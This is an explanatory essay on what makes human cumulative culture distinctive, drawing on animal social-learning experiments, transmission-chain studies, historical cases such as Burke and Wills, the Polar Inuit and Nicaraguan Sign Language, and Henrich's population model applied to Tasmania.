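Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open exactly what the chimpanzees learned. The chimpanzees might have copied the sequence of actions, or learned only that the ball and the drawer both mattered and worked out the rest. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate themselves*, Edwin van Leeuwen cautions that this is only one study and that humans are much more inclined to learn socially.

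It is also hard to prove that animals cannot invent a technique. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees tested alone invented only part of a technique, but some members of a group that had seen no demonstration eventually discovered all of it. A longer trial or a larger group can show that an invention that seemed impossible is only rare.

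Other chimpanzees have failed to learn a skill that was central to human evolution. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees never learned to make and use stone flakes, even after several kinds of demonstration, up to the full procedure. The sample was small, all the animals were adults, and the demonstrators were human. Researchers have had somewhat different results with apes raised by people.

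### What the bumblebees did

Bumblebees, whose brains are smaller than a sesame seed, produced almost the same result as the chimpanzees. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues built a small box with sugar solution under a clear lid. To reach the solution, a bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The longer trial exceeded the time most bumblebees spend foraging in their whole lives.

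The researchers needed about two days to train each demonstrator, and had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab to get the bees to move it. They then paired demonstrators with 15 untrained bees, which never received a reward for the first step. Five of the untrained bees learned to open the box. Three of these had comparable solo sessions afterwards, and two opened ten or more boxes.

The bees may have learned simply by following their demonstrators. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, and none of their five partners learned. Others squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement, and five of their ten partners learned. A bee that followed closely behind had to squeeze through the same gap, so it performed the right movements without needing to imitate them. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, review earlier evidence that bumblebees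 learn to associate other bees with food, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a sound with it. Bees that have learned to expect bitter substances near other bees stop using those bees as a guide.

The bumblebee result suggests that an animal with a very small brain can learn from others what it could not discover alone. If so, that ability cannot by itself explain the human breakthrough. The result does not show that bees have cumulative culture, because people devised the solution and nobody tested whether a colony would maintain or improve it. Most colonies of this species die out each year, leaving young queens little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

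### Accumulation in other animals

Some animals improve on what others have done. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons repeatedly flew home from an unfamiliar place. When experimenters kept replacing one member of each pair with a new bird, the pairs found efficient routes faster than birds that always flew alone or with the same partner. This meets Mesoudi and Thornton's four minimum conditions for cumulative culture. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the same route, and the improvement soon has to stop because no route can be shorter than a straight line.

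Wild traditions can also change over decades. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque called Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to wash off the sand. Within ten years, macaques were washing potatoes in the sea between bites, perhaps for the salty taste. By the 1980s some were digging their own pools out of sight of thieves. These changes look cumulative, but nobody can rerun the history to check whether each version depended on the one before.

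Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from such cases that the usual explanation of human success is wrong. They compared human culture with animal traditions and with other kinds of inheritance, such as chemical changes that affect how genes work and can pass from parent to offspring. They found that neither accumulation nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time.

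Morgan and Feldman propose that human culture is special because it is open-ended, meaning that there is no evident limit to what it can come to include. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* gives clothing, table manners and storytelling as examples, and contrasts them with animal cultures that affect a few crucial activities such as courtship and feeding. However, van Leeuwen et al. (2025) list animal traditions with no obvious practical use, including capuchins that put their fingers in one another's mouths and dolphins that "walk" on their tails. These examples broaden the range of animal culture, but they do not suggest that it keeps expanding.

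Open-endedness describes the gap better than accumulation does, because it distinguishes a pigeon's route from the history of transport. It explains the gap less well, since we still need to know what makes a culture open-ended. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions three candidates: setting new goals, combining familiar parts into new wholes, and reasoning by analogy. All three are abilities of individual minds, so the proposal could strengthen the cognitive explanation. It could also fit the cultural one, since people have more to combine when their culture has already accumulated many techniques.

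The claim that animals have cumulative culture is also controversial. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the proposed cases generally lack sustained increases in complexity, and attributes part of the dispute to the lack of an agreed definition. According to Migliano and Vinicius, no chimpanzee tool or sequence of tool use has accumulated more than about three to five parts.

### Teaching people to chip stone

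Experiments with adults can show which ways of learning preserve a skill and which allow it to improve, but they cannot explain what separates people from apes, because every participant is human. Experimenters usually arrange participants in a transmission chain, in which each person represents a generation and their work or advice goes to the next person.

*Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind, in which 184 adults, arranged in chains, learned to strike flakes like those of the Oldowan. Some learners had only finished flakes to study, while others could watch a toolmaker at work. In the remaining chains, the toolmaker taught by slowing down and adjusting the learner's grip, by gesturing freely, or by talking.

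Teaching improved performance, most of all when the teacher could talk, but watching alone brought no clear benefit over studying finished flakes. The team suggested that Oldowan tools may have changed so little for some 700,000 years because their makers learned by watching. They also suggested that Acheulean tools, which were harder to make, may have required teaching or a simple form of language.

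The lessons were very short, which probably exaggerates the value of talking. A sentence such as "hit nearer the edge" can save an hour of trial and error, but a child who grew up among toolmakers had years to discover the same thing. The learners were also adults from a society where people usually explain things in words. The experiment therefore shows that language speeds up the learning of a simple stone technique, but it is much weaker evidence that the technique ever depended on language.

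People can sometimes improve tools without accurate copying. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites experiments in which simple tools improved as they passed along chains of learners, even though the learners saw only the finished product. They could work out how to make it because its design was easy to understand, as a person might with a clay pot of a particular shape. Teaching becomes more valuable as tools become more complex, because it is harder to tell from the finished object how someone made it.

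### A wheel that improved without better understanding

Working out how an object was made by examining it requires reasoning about objects, and researchers disagree about how much cumulative culture depends on such reasoning. Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), using a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. Participants tried to make the wheel roll as fast as possible by sliding a weight on each of its four spokes toward the axle or the rim. Each person in a chain saw arrangements the previous person had used and the wheel's speed with each one.

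Two physical principles affect the wheel's speed. A weight's resistance to being spun is proportional to the square of its distance from the axle, so halving the distance cuts the resistance to a quarter. An unbalanced wheel can also start faster if its heavier side is in the right position. To measure understanding, the experimenters showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would go faster.

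The wheels became faster from one generation to the next, but participants at the end of the chains understood them no better than those at the beginning. In some chains, people could also write down a theory for the next person, but the theories did not speed up progress. They usually dealt with only one of the two principles, and people who inherited one tended to neglect the other principle.

A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each person tries five arrangements at random and passes on the best so far. On average, the first person's best will beat about 83 percent of all possible arrangements. After five people and 25 attempts, the best will beat about 96 percent. Nobody needs to understand why a wheel is fast, as long as each person can see which one was fastest.

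Random changes work in this experiment, where there are only four weights to move and a test takes seconds. But most random changes to a boat would make it worse, and the inventor could drown testing them. The participants also did not invent the wheel, the track or the idea of moving the weights, so the experiment provides no evidence that people could have invented these without causal reasoning.

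### The technical-reasoning reply

In *The elephant in the room* (2020), François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue that researchers have concentrated too much on social learning. They propose that cumulative technology depends above all on technical reasoning, the ability to work out from objects' physical properties how they will act on one another. People use it to see that a sharp stone will cut a hide, for example. In their view, people also need it to learn from others, because a learner who watches someone make a bow must grasp which features matter. They see social learning as a source of ideas that people understand, reproduce and improve through technical reasoning.

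In *A theory limited in scope and evidence*, Miu, Boyd and colleagues (2020) replied on behalf of the cultural approach. They welcomed the attention to how people innovate but said the theory had too little data and explanatory power and failed to integrate the existing evidence. Cultural evolutionists more generally object that if people copy whoever is most successful, useful changes will survive even when nobody knows why they work.

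*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak et al., 2021) partly repeated the wheel experiment and reported that understanding increased along the chains as the wheels improved. This contradicts the original experiment's most striking finding, but it doesn't show which change caused the other. People later in a chain may understand more because they had better wheels to learn from.

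The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Derex and colleagues argued that improvement does not require understanding, which is compatible with understanding being very helpful. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their findings do not rule out an influence of causal reasoning, and the extent of that influence is an open question. Technical reasoning probably matters most when people start using a new physical effect, and least when they adjust something that already works.

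Even if technical reasoning fully explained how people improved the wheel in these experiments, it could explain the human capability jump only if chimpanzees have much less of it. The best evidence that they do comes from the toddler study, where children did moderately better than chimpanzees on tasks about causes.

### Reasoning or learning from others

The largest and most consistent difference is how readily humans learn from a demonstration. Most toddlers could solve a problem after one or a few, whereas most chimpanzees in Zambia did not learn to use the peanut box even after dozens. Since 14 of the chimpanzees did learn, this is better described as a difference of degree than as an ability chimpanzees lack. Teaching in words and readily giving rewards away look more like differences in kind, although both could depend on language and upbringing as well as inherited abilities.

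The difference may have more to do with motivation than with a special mechanism for copying. Singh and colleagues report that social learning uses much of the same neural machinery as other learning, in animals as different as flies and people. But humans pay more attention to what others do and are willing to work on skills that bring no benefit for years. In the New Guinea village of Langda, boys begin learning to make stone adzes at 12 or 13 and may need ten years or more to reach the highest level. An apprentice needs the non-social ability to imagine a distant future in which the effort will have been worthwhile.

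At the ages tested, children and apes differ less in reasoning than in social learning, and the evidence for the difference in reasoning is less direct. Young children seem better than apes at inferring hidden causes, and some can solve a three-stage puzzle box alone. These abilities also help with social learning, because a child who understands why a button matters needs to copy less. The experiments therefore support an early human advantage in learning from others, but they don't establish that this advantage is separate from reasoning. They fit a combination of cultural and cognitive explanations better than either alone, because several modest differences could together allow far more culture to accumulate.

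These experiments do not show how much of this advantage is inherited. Even the youngest children had spent more than two years among people who talked to them, pointed things out and rewarded them for copying, so they may have learned some of their skill at learning from others.

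## People cut off from culture and apes raised within it

Finding out how much of a toddler's skill at learning is inherited would require raising some children without human culture and some apes within it. Raising children that way would be unethical, and the few children known to have grown up in isolation also suffered severe neglect, which harms a child in so many ways that we can learn little from their cases. Other evidence comes from explorers who ran out of food where local people were thriving, epidemics that killed the people who knew how to make essential tools, deaf children who grew up with no language they could perceive, and apes that psychologists raised among people. In each case, either the brain or the culture stayed roughly constant while the other varied.

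### Explorers without local knowledge

In August 1860 an expedition left Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. It was among the most expensive in the country's history, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. Four men reached the north coast, and one died on the way back. The other three, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, returned to their depot at Cooper Creek in April 1861, about nine hours after the party waiting there had left. They tried to cross the desert to a police station, ran short of water and had to live along the creek. The Yandruwandha people were living there on fish and on cakes made from nardoo, a small fern.

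The men ate well while the Yandruwandha fed them. When they tried to feed themselves, according to Philip Clarke's account in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), Wills spent part of a day looking for nardoo, which he thought grew on a tree. A week later King noticed the hard little spore cases lying on a mudflat, and the men began to gather and pound them. The flour filled their stomachs, but they kept getting weaker. "Starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", Wills wrote shortly before he died. Burke died at about the same time. King joined a Yandruwandha band, which fed him until a relief party arrived in September.

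Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. A person who eats too much of it can develop beriberi, a disease that damages the nerves and heart. King had nerve damage for the rest of his life and died at 33.

It is less clear what the men did wrong, and the evidence does not firmly support the usual story that they skipped one essential step. The National Museum of Australia states that they ate the plant raw, while State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* blames a failure to soak it. *Wernicke's encephalopathy*, a medical review, describes the soaking explanation only as speculation, but adds that the enzyme in nardoo can withstand high temperatures, so baking alone might not have made the flour safe. Aboriginal methods also varied. Clarke quotes an observer in the 1890s who saw people pound the dry cases, mix the flour with water and bake the dough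 in ashes. Edwin Welch, who helped lead the relief party, described people making a raw paste by sprinkling water on the flour as they ground it.

The case has other confounds. The men were exhausted and underfed before they ate any nardoo, and the Yandruwandha ate theirs with plenty of fish, caught in nets strung across the waterholes. Burke once refused a gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver, so pride contributed to the disaster as well as ignorance. Clarke also describes two other Europeans from the expedition, Lyons and McPherson, who lived for weeks on small amounts of nardoo flour and survived. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, had left them with local people before going for help. The two men probably learned more about the plant than Burke's party did, but they may also have survived because they ate less of it, for a shorter time.

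Two expeditions that wintered at the same place in the Arctic make a closer comparison. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how Sir John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice at King William Island in 1846. The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for centuries, but Franklin's men, who had two years to learn how to live there, all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and sailed on safely. But Franklin also had more than a hundred men to feed, while Amundsen had six, and lead from tinned food may have poisoned Franklin's crew.

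Even with these confounds, the explorers' failures count against the idea that intelligence alone lets people live anywhere. But they do not show that a healthy group could never have worked out how to live in these places. The ancestors of the Yandruwandha and the Netsilik must have done so, but over many generations, and they probably moved into new country gradually, bringing skills from similar places nearby.

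### Tools that the Polar Inuit lost

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test because the same population lost its knowledge and later regained it. Boyd and colleagues report that an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who knew the most, and that by custom the survivors buried the dead with their belongings. Visitors in the 1850s and early 1860s found people without kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fish spears). Without these tools, the Inuit could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams. Their snow houses also lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in.

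They remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not make them. In about 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and they took up the tools immediately. Around the turn of the century, their kayaks still looked like the broad ones of Baffin Island, not the slim ones of West Greenland, which is good evidence that they had learned the design from the visitors rather than reinventing it.

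Forty years is far too short for brains to have deteriorated and recovered, so biology cannot explain the loss. The damage it did is harder to determine. The population shrank while the tools were missing and grew after they returned, but disease could have caused much of the decline, and the newcomers' labour and company may have aided the recovery along with their skills. The epidemic also left fewer people to experiment. The case therefore shows that a small group can fail to reinvent a tool it badly needs, though a larger group might have succeeded. Losses elsewhere, above all in Tasmania, have led researchers to model how population size affects which skills people keep.

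### Bitter manioc and knowledge without understanding

The kayak-makers knew what a kayak was for, but people can also inherit a procedure without knowing what its steps do. The best-known example is the preparation of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. In a chapter excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash them to separate the liquid from the fiber and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

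A cook who takes a shortcut and only boils the roots removes the bitterness but leaves much of the poison. *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides* reports that boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves half or more of the cyanide, probably because heat disables the plant enzymes that would otherwise break down the cyanide-containing compounds. Grating the raw root first breaks open its cells and gives the enzymes time to work. A cook who follows the steps in the right order doesn't need to know this chemistry.

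In 1981, doctors in Nampula, Mozambique, saw many patients with sudden paralysis of the legs. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* explains that hungry people had not waited long enough for their cassava to become safe. Malnutrition had probably also made them more vulnerable. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* cites studies from the Democratic Republic of the Congo that found cognitive impairment in children from affected areas, even in some without paralysis. Preparing cassava properly therefore also protects the cognitive abilities children need to learn the cooking tradition.

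Henrich argues that such practices survive because people trust tradition over their own judgment. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin doubt that the Tukanoans need to trust tradition that much. They point out that the most laborious steps have an obvious benefit, since they remove the bitterness and the risk of violent illness. The later wait takes little effort. They asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist who had measured the cyanide, whether the wait had any other effect, and she said it gave the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people liked. A cook might therefore wait two days to get better bread.

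This objection weakens the case for blind copying but not the case for culture. A woman who waits for the flavor still protects her family from a danger she does not know about, and she still learned the procedure from someone else. Mercier and Morin acknowledge that the taste for sour bread may be acquired, and they suggest testing this by giving people from other cultures both kinds of bread to see which they prefer.

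*The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* examined how well skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, understand their own technology by comparing their beliefs about bow design with the results of engineering research. A commentary, *Cultural evolution* (2021), concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. A bow-maker may still understand several of the design trade-offs while missing others.

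Partial understanding can also combine with lucky copying errors to produce a useful design. Boyd and colleagues describe how Jens Reimer, a hunter in West Greenland, tried in 1824 to steady his kayak for shooting by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their crude rudders below the waterline, where they worked much better.

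### Deaf children who had to invent a language

Stranded explorers had already absorbed one culture before they failed to learn another. Deaf children with hearing parents can lack something more basic, because they cannot learn a language in the ordinary way if nobody around them signs. They still have people who care for them and use tools in front of them, and many invent gestures, called home signs, to communicate with their families.

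The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that such children combine gestures in a fairly consistent order. For example, they usually make the sign for an object before the sign for what happens to it. The gesture sentences of children in the United States and Taiwan resembled each other more than they resembled those of the children's own mothers. This is some of the best evidence that human children contribute a good deal to language themselves. Chimpanzees gesture too, but nobody has seen a young one turn its gestures into a comparable system.

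But home signs have limits. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported on four adult home signers in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money. They held up fingers to communicate numbers, but above three the count was often only approximate. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never attended school did not have this trouble, so lack of schooling cannot explain it. The home signers apparently lacked a learned list of number words, which most people acquire so early that counting feels natural.

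Nicaraguan Sign Language developed into a full language after home signers began to meet. Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of them together. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and had little success, but the pupils pooled their gestures in the playground and on the school buses. Younger children who joined them learned the shared signs and changed them.

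In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared successive groups of these pupils by asking them to describe events such as something rolling down a hill. The earliest pupils usually showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, much as hearing people do when they gesture. Later pupils more often made one sign for rolling and another for going down. Someone with separate signs can combine them with others to describe something rolling up a hill or walking down one.

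The new language also seems to have helped its users reason about other people. Jennie Pyers and Senghas tested whether adults from the first group could predict that someone who has not seen an object move will look for it in the wrong place. Many failed, although hearing children usually pass such tests by about age five. Two years later, after the adults had learned more signs for thinking and knowing, they did much better.

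The groups differed in the age at which they met other signers as well as in the language available to them. The first pupils were older, and learning a language is harder later in childhood. The younger pupils' flexible minds may therefore have contributed to the new grammar, along with the earlier signs they built on. Some researchers attribute that grammar to an inherited capacity for language, while others think grammar arises whenever people repeatedly learn and use a system of signs. On either account, the pupils needed both a community and human brains. The first group had much the same brains as the later ones but did not produce the mature language by themselves.

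### Apes brought up by people

Since the 1930s, psychologists have also raised apes within human culture. Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua was ahead of him at many tasks at first but never learned to speak. Another chimpanzee, Viki, learned to say only about four words after years of training. Chimpanzees have limited vocal control, which restricts their speech, so later researchers taught them signs instead. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned well over a hundred. Her adopted son, Loulis, learned about fifty, mainly from other chimpanzees, while the humans around him avoided signing. The signs passed to a new generation but did not develop into a richer language.

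Kanzi, a bonobo who lived from 1980 to 2025, went further than any of them. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues were trying to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. She made little progress, but Kanzi, an infant nobody was teaching, began using the symbols himself and eventually learned a few hundred. When he was eight, the researchers gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he was unlikely to have heard them before, and he responded correctly to 72 percent. A two-year-old girl who took the same test scored 66 percent.

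Kanzi's understanding had gaps that the total doesn't show. The linguist Robert Truswell later reexamined the records and found that when someone asked Kanzi for two things at once, he often dealt with only one. The girl did much better on those requests. Kanzi's own messages were simpler than the ones he understood. Most were a single symbol, and nearly all were requests for food, play or another activity. A child at Kanzi's level is usually telling stories and asking why within a couple of years, but Kanzi's grammar hardly developed.

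Kanzi also learned to make stone tools, which the four captive adult chimpanzees described earlier did not. The archaeologists Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick showed him how to strike a flake that he could use to cut a cord and open a box of food. Kanzi discovered that throwing the stone at a hard floor was easier. He improved with practice, but his flakes remained cruder than those from the oldest Oldowan sites. This difference may not be entirely due to the brain, because an ape's hand is poorly shaped for this work.

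A human upbringing seems to improve apes' imitation as well. In 1993 Michael Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger found that three apes raised by people copied new actions on objects about as well as toddlers did, while three apes raised by their own mothers did much worse. If this holds generally, tests of ordinary captive apes underestimate what an ape brain can learn. It would also support the idea that toddlers owe part of their copying skill to the people who raise them.

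All of this evidence comes from a handful of animals. Kanzi is famous because he was exceptional, his caregivers may have interpreted him generously, and no laboratory fully reproduces a human childhood. Apes raised by their mothers in captivity are also a poor baseline, since many have dull lives. These problems could change the estimate of how much Kanzi gained, but they are unlikely to explain why he progressed no further. He never put together more than very short messages, despite having far more exposure to an existing language than any home signer. The home signers' successors created a full language within a few decades.

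Comparing Kanzi with the home signers shows that the brain matters, and the case of the Polar Inuit shows that a good brain is not enough. Human capability depends on accumulated culture and on a brain that can absorb it and add to it. The Kanzi comparison does not show how small a change in the brain would have been sufficient, because a bonobo's brain is only about a quarter the size of a human's and Kanzi differed from a child in many other ways.

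### The last 10,000 years

The strongest case for culture comes from the history of the whole species. Ten thousand years ago there were probably fewer than ten million people, and nearly all of them lived by foraging. There are now more than eight billion, and most depend on farming and industry. This change took about 400 generations. Richerson and Boyd note that complex cultural adaptations need many people and considerable time to develop, but far less time than biological ones.

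Speed alone would not rule out a genetic cause, because selection has continued to act on human populations during this period. Geography provides a better argument against one. The ancestors of Native Americans separated from those of the first Eurasian farmers before anyone farmed, and the two groups then had almost no contact for thousands of years. Both nevertheless domesticated crops, built cities and invented writing. As with the Khoe-San, the simplest explanation is that both groups inherited the necessary abilities from their common ancestors.

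Later changes were even faster. Japan had no railways in 1850 and was designing its own aircraft by the 1930s. The Japanese acquired foreign techniques, adapted them and built schools to teach them within about three generations. Children from communities that foraged until recently can also master what the descendants of farmers invented, given the necessary schooling.

The climate changed as well as culture. It became warmer and steadier about 11,700 years ago, which probably explains why farming began in several places within a few thousand years, but it cannot explain industry, which came much later. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests also rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, too quickly for genetic change to be the main cause. Better nutrition and longer schooling are among the likely reasons, and both are largely products of culture.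 If the higher scores reflect even a modest real improvement in reasoning, culture has recently been making individuals better at reasoning as well as giving them more knowledge and tools.

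## Mathematical models of how culture builds up or is lost

After an epidemic killed the Polar Inuit who knew how to build kayaks, the survivors had no kayaks for about forty years. Mathematical models can help explain why one group loses a skill like this while another keeps improving its skills. Some models vary how much each generation learns from the last, and others vary how many people there are to learn from.

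### A small change in what each generation keeps

The earlier example of a group inventing ten techniques per generation uses a very simple model, meant only as an illustration. If a group keeps a share p of its skills each generation and adds c new ones, the number of skills it has levels off at c/(1 − p), where losses equal additions.

People also make new skills out of old ones. Someone who can twist cord and carve hooks may invent the fishing line. Suppose existing skills generate new ones at a rate g, so a group with 100 skills and a g of 0.02 gains two extra skills per generation. The number of skills still levels off, at c/(1 − p − g), if p + g is below 1, but it grows without limit if p + g is above 1.

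With g at 0.02, a group that keeps 97 percent of its skills each generation levels off at 100c. If a group keeps 99 percent, its stock eventually doubles about every 70 generations, or 1,750 years if a generation lasts 25 years. The two groups would look much alike for a long time. If both start with nothing, they have about 51c and 101c after 70 generations, but 100c and more than 100,000c after 700.

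A small cognitive change could therefore have a very large effect on culture, a possibility that also matters in arguments about AI. But the calculation does not show that the change was cognitive. Better memory could raise the share of skills people keep from 97 to 99 percent, but so could more patient parents or more frequent visits between neighboring groups.

The model also makes the slow pace of the Middle Stone Age harder to explain. A stock that doubled every 70 generations would double more than a hundred times in 200,000 years, which is absurd. If the model is even roughly right, groups in that period cannot have stayed above the threshold for long. We would expect a patchy record like Africa's if some groups rose above the threshold for a while and then fell back.

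### Simulations of fidelity

Lewis and Laland (2012) used a more realistic model in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. Each simulated group began with two of ten basic traits. At each step, the group either invented another basic trait, combined two traits it already had, modified one, or lost one. Less useful traits were more likely to disappear. Each simulation ran for 5,000 steps, and Lewis and Laland varied how often each kind of event occurred.

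Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of all events, and it became much richer when that share fell from 50 to 40 percent. The loss rate alone accounted for 75 percent of the variation in a combined measure of how cumulative the cultures were. The rate of combination accounted for 30 percent, and the rate of completely new invention had no significant effect.

The threshold at one half follows from the model's design. Every event in this version of the model adds or removes a trait, so the number of traits in a group must shrink on average when most events are losses. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and loss still mattered most. But they represented fidelity indirectly, by varying how often traits disappeared, and relied on earlier work which found that traits last much longer when people copy them more accurately.

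In one set of their simulations on creativity, with a loss rate of 40 percent, half of the gains were new inventions, and the number of traits levelled off. In another set with the same loss rate, only a sixth of the gains were new inventions, and the rest came from combining or modifying existing traits. The number of traits then grew exponentially, provided that larger cultures also changed faster. These results support Paige's emphasis on combination and suggest that accurate copying is not always enough for rapid growth.

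*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* simulated how such copying could have evolved together with larger brains. When the simulated animals already relied on learning from one another, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85 percent. When most animals initially learned alone, which is a more plausible starting point, the required fidelity rose to nearly 100 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they chose assumptions unfavorable to social learning, so these percentages may be too high.

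This could help explain why cumulative culture is so rare. Copying others well brings little benefit if they know nothing worth copying, so a species might have to bear the disadvantages of a brain that learns better before there is much to learn. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests a related explanation. In its model, accurate copying evolves when learning alone is burdensome and infrequent, and these strict conditions could be why many animals learn socially but few accumulate culture.

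Nobody knows how close any real species came to these thresholds. Lewis and Laland noted that no one had measured typical fidelity in different species, or even for different ways of learning. Their model therefore shows that a small change could have been enough, but not that our ancestors went through one.

### Henrich's model of skill and population

Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) models how many people a group needs to keep a difficult skill. In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a group of N people. A typical copy falls short of the expert's level by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Copies also vary by an amount β, because learners misremember, guess and experiment in different ways. Occasionally a lucky learner surpasses the expert.

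Henrich describes this variation with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average is 0.577β above its most common value. The best of N people will on average be β(0.577 + ln N) above that most common value, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best person is therefore expected to be β ln N ahead of the average person.

The next generation copies the expert. The most common result is α below the expert's level, so the average result is α − 0.577β below it. The average skill of the group therefore rises by the expert's lead and falls by the average copying loss:

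change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill stays constant when this equals zero, which gives a critical population of e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 7 and β is 1, the critical population is about 616. In a group of that size, the expert is 6.42 units ahead of the average person, and the average learner falls short of the expert by the same amount. A group of 100 loses 1.8 units of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 gains 0.5. The table adds an easier skill and a harder one, with β still at 1.

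| Difficulty (α) | Critical population | Change with 100 people | Change with 1,000 | Change with 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | −0.8 | +1.5 | +2.9 |
| 7 | 616 | −1.8 | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| 8 | 1,674 | −2.8 | −0.5 | +0.9 |

N is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be much larger than the number in a single camp. Migliano and Vinicius report that hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average, from every 6 days among the Ache to every 63 in the Kalahari. Because they move so often, they meet many possible teachers, even if they live with only a few dozen people at a time.

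Variation in copying helps in this model, because it produces the lucky learners who surpass the expert. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and skill would never change. Henrich also considered learners who copy their parents instead of the expert. They slow change in either direction but don't alter the critical population size, as long as some learners still copy the expert.

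Cognition and population are interchangeable in this equation. Lowering α by one unit, perhaps through better attention or clearer language, has the same effect as multiplying the population by 2.7. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities and suggests that Neanderthals may have had simpler technology because they lived in smaller or less connected groups. That is possible, but a slightly larger α would have had the same result, so we cannot tell from artifacts whether cognition or population differed.

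### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain why the Tasmanian toolkit was so small. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, leaving a strait about 200 kilometers wide. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Mainland Aboriginal people had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and tools with handles.

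Some of the difference was due to loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. The Tasmanians also seem to have lost warm fitted clothing, which they may have made with some of those tools. But their stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

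This mixture of loss and improvement counts in the model's favor. Henrich illustrates it with a fall from 4,000 interacting learners to 1,000. In the table above, such a fall turns slow improvement into decline for the hardest skill, while the other two keep improving, but more slowly. Henrich calculates that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanian adults were learning any one craft at the time of European contact. He starts from an estimated population of 4,000, excludes children, and assumes that men and women practised different crafts.

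Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. One has argued that grease and ochre on the skin may protect people from the weather better than clothes, and another that seals and seabirds made fishing a waste of effort. Henrich points in reply to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the coast is similar to Tasmania's but the climate is colder. Its people used bows, barbed spears, seal nets and sewn skins. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

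The comparison is good evidence that such tools had some use on a cold coast. It is weaker evidence that population explains the difference in tools, because the two peoples had separate histories and differed in many other ways. Henrich also cites the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest equipment for getting food.

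The evidence about fishing is uncertain too. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that the Tasmanians were disgusted by fish. But one archaeologist has suggested that the older bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. That suggestion does not explain why seal bones still appear at the sites after the fish bones stop. Henrich's argument does not depend on fishing, since the other differences from the mainland would remain.

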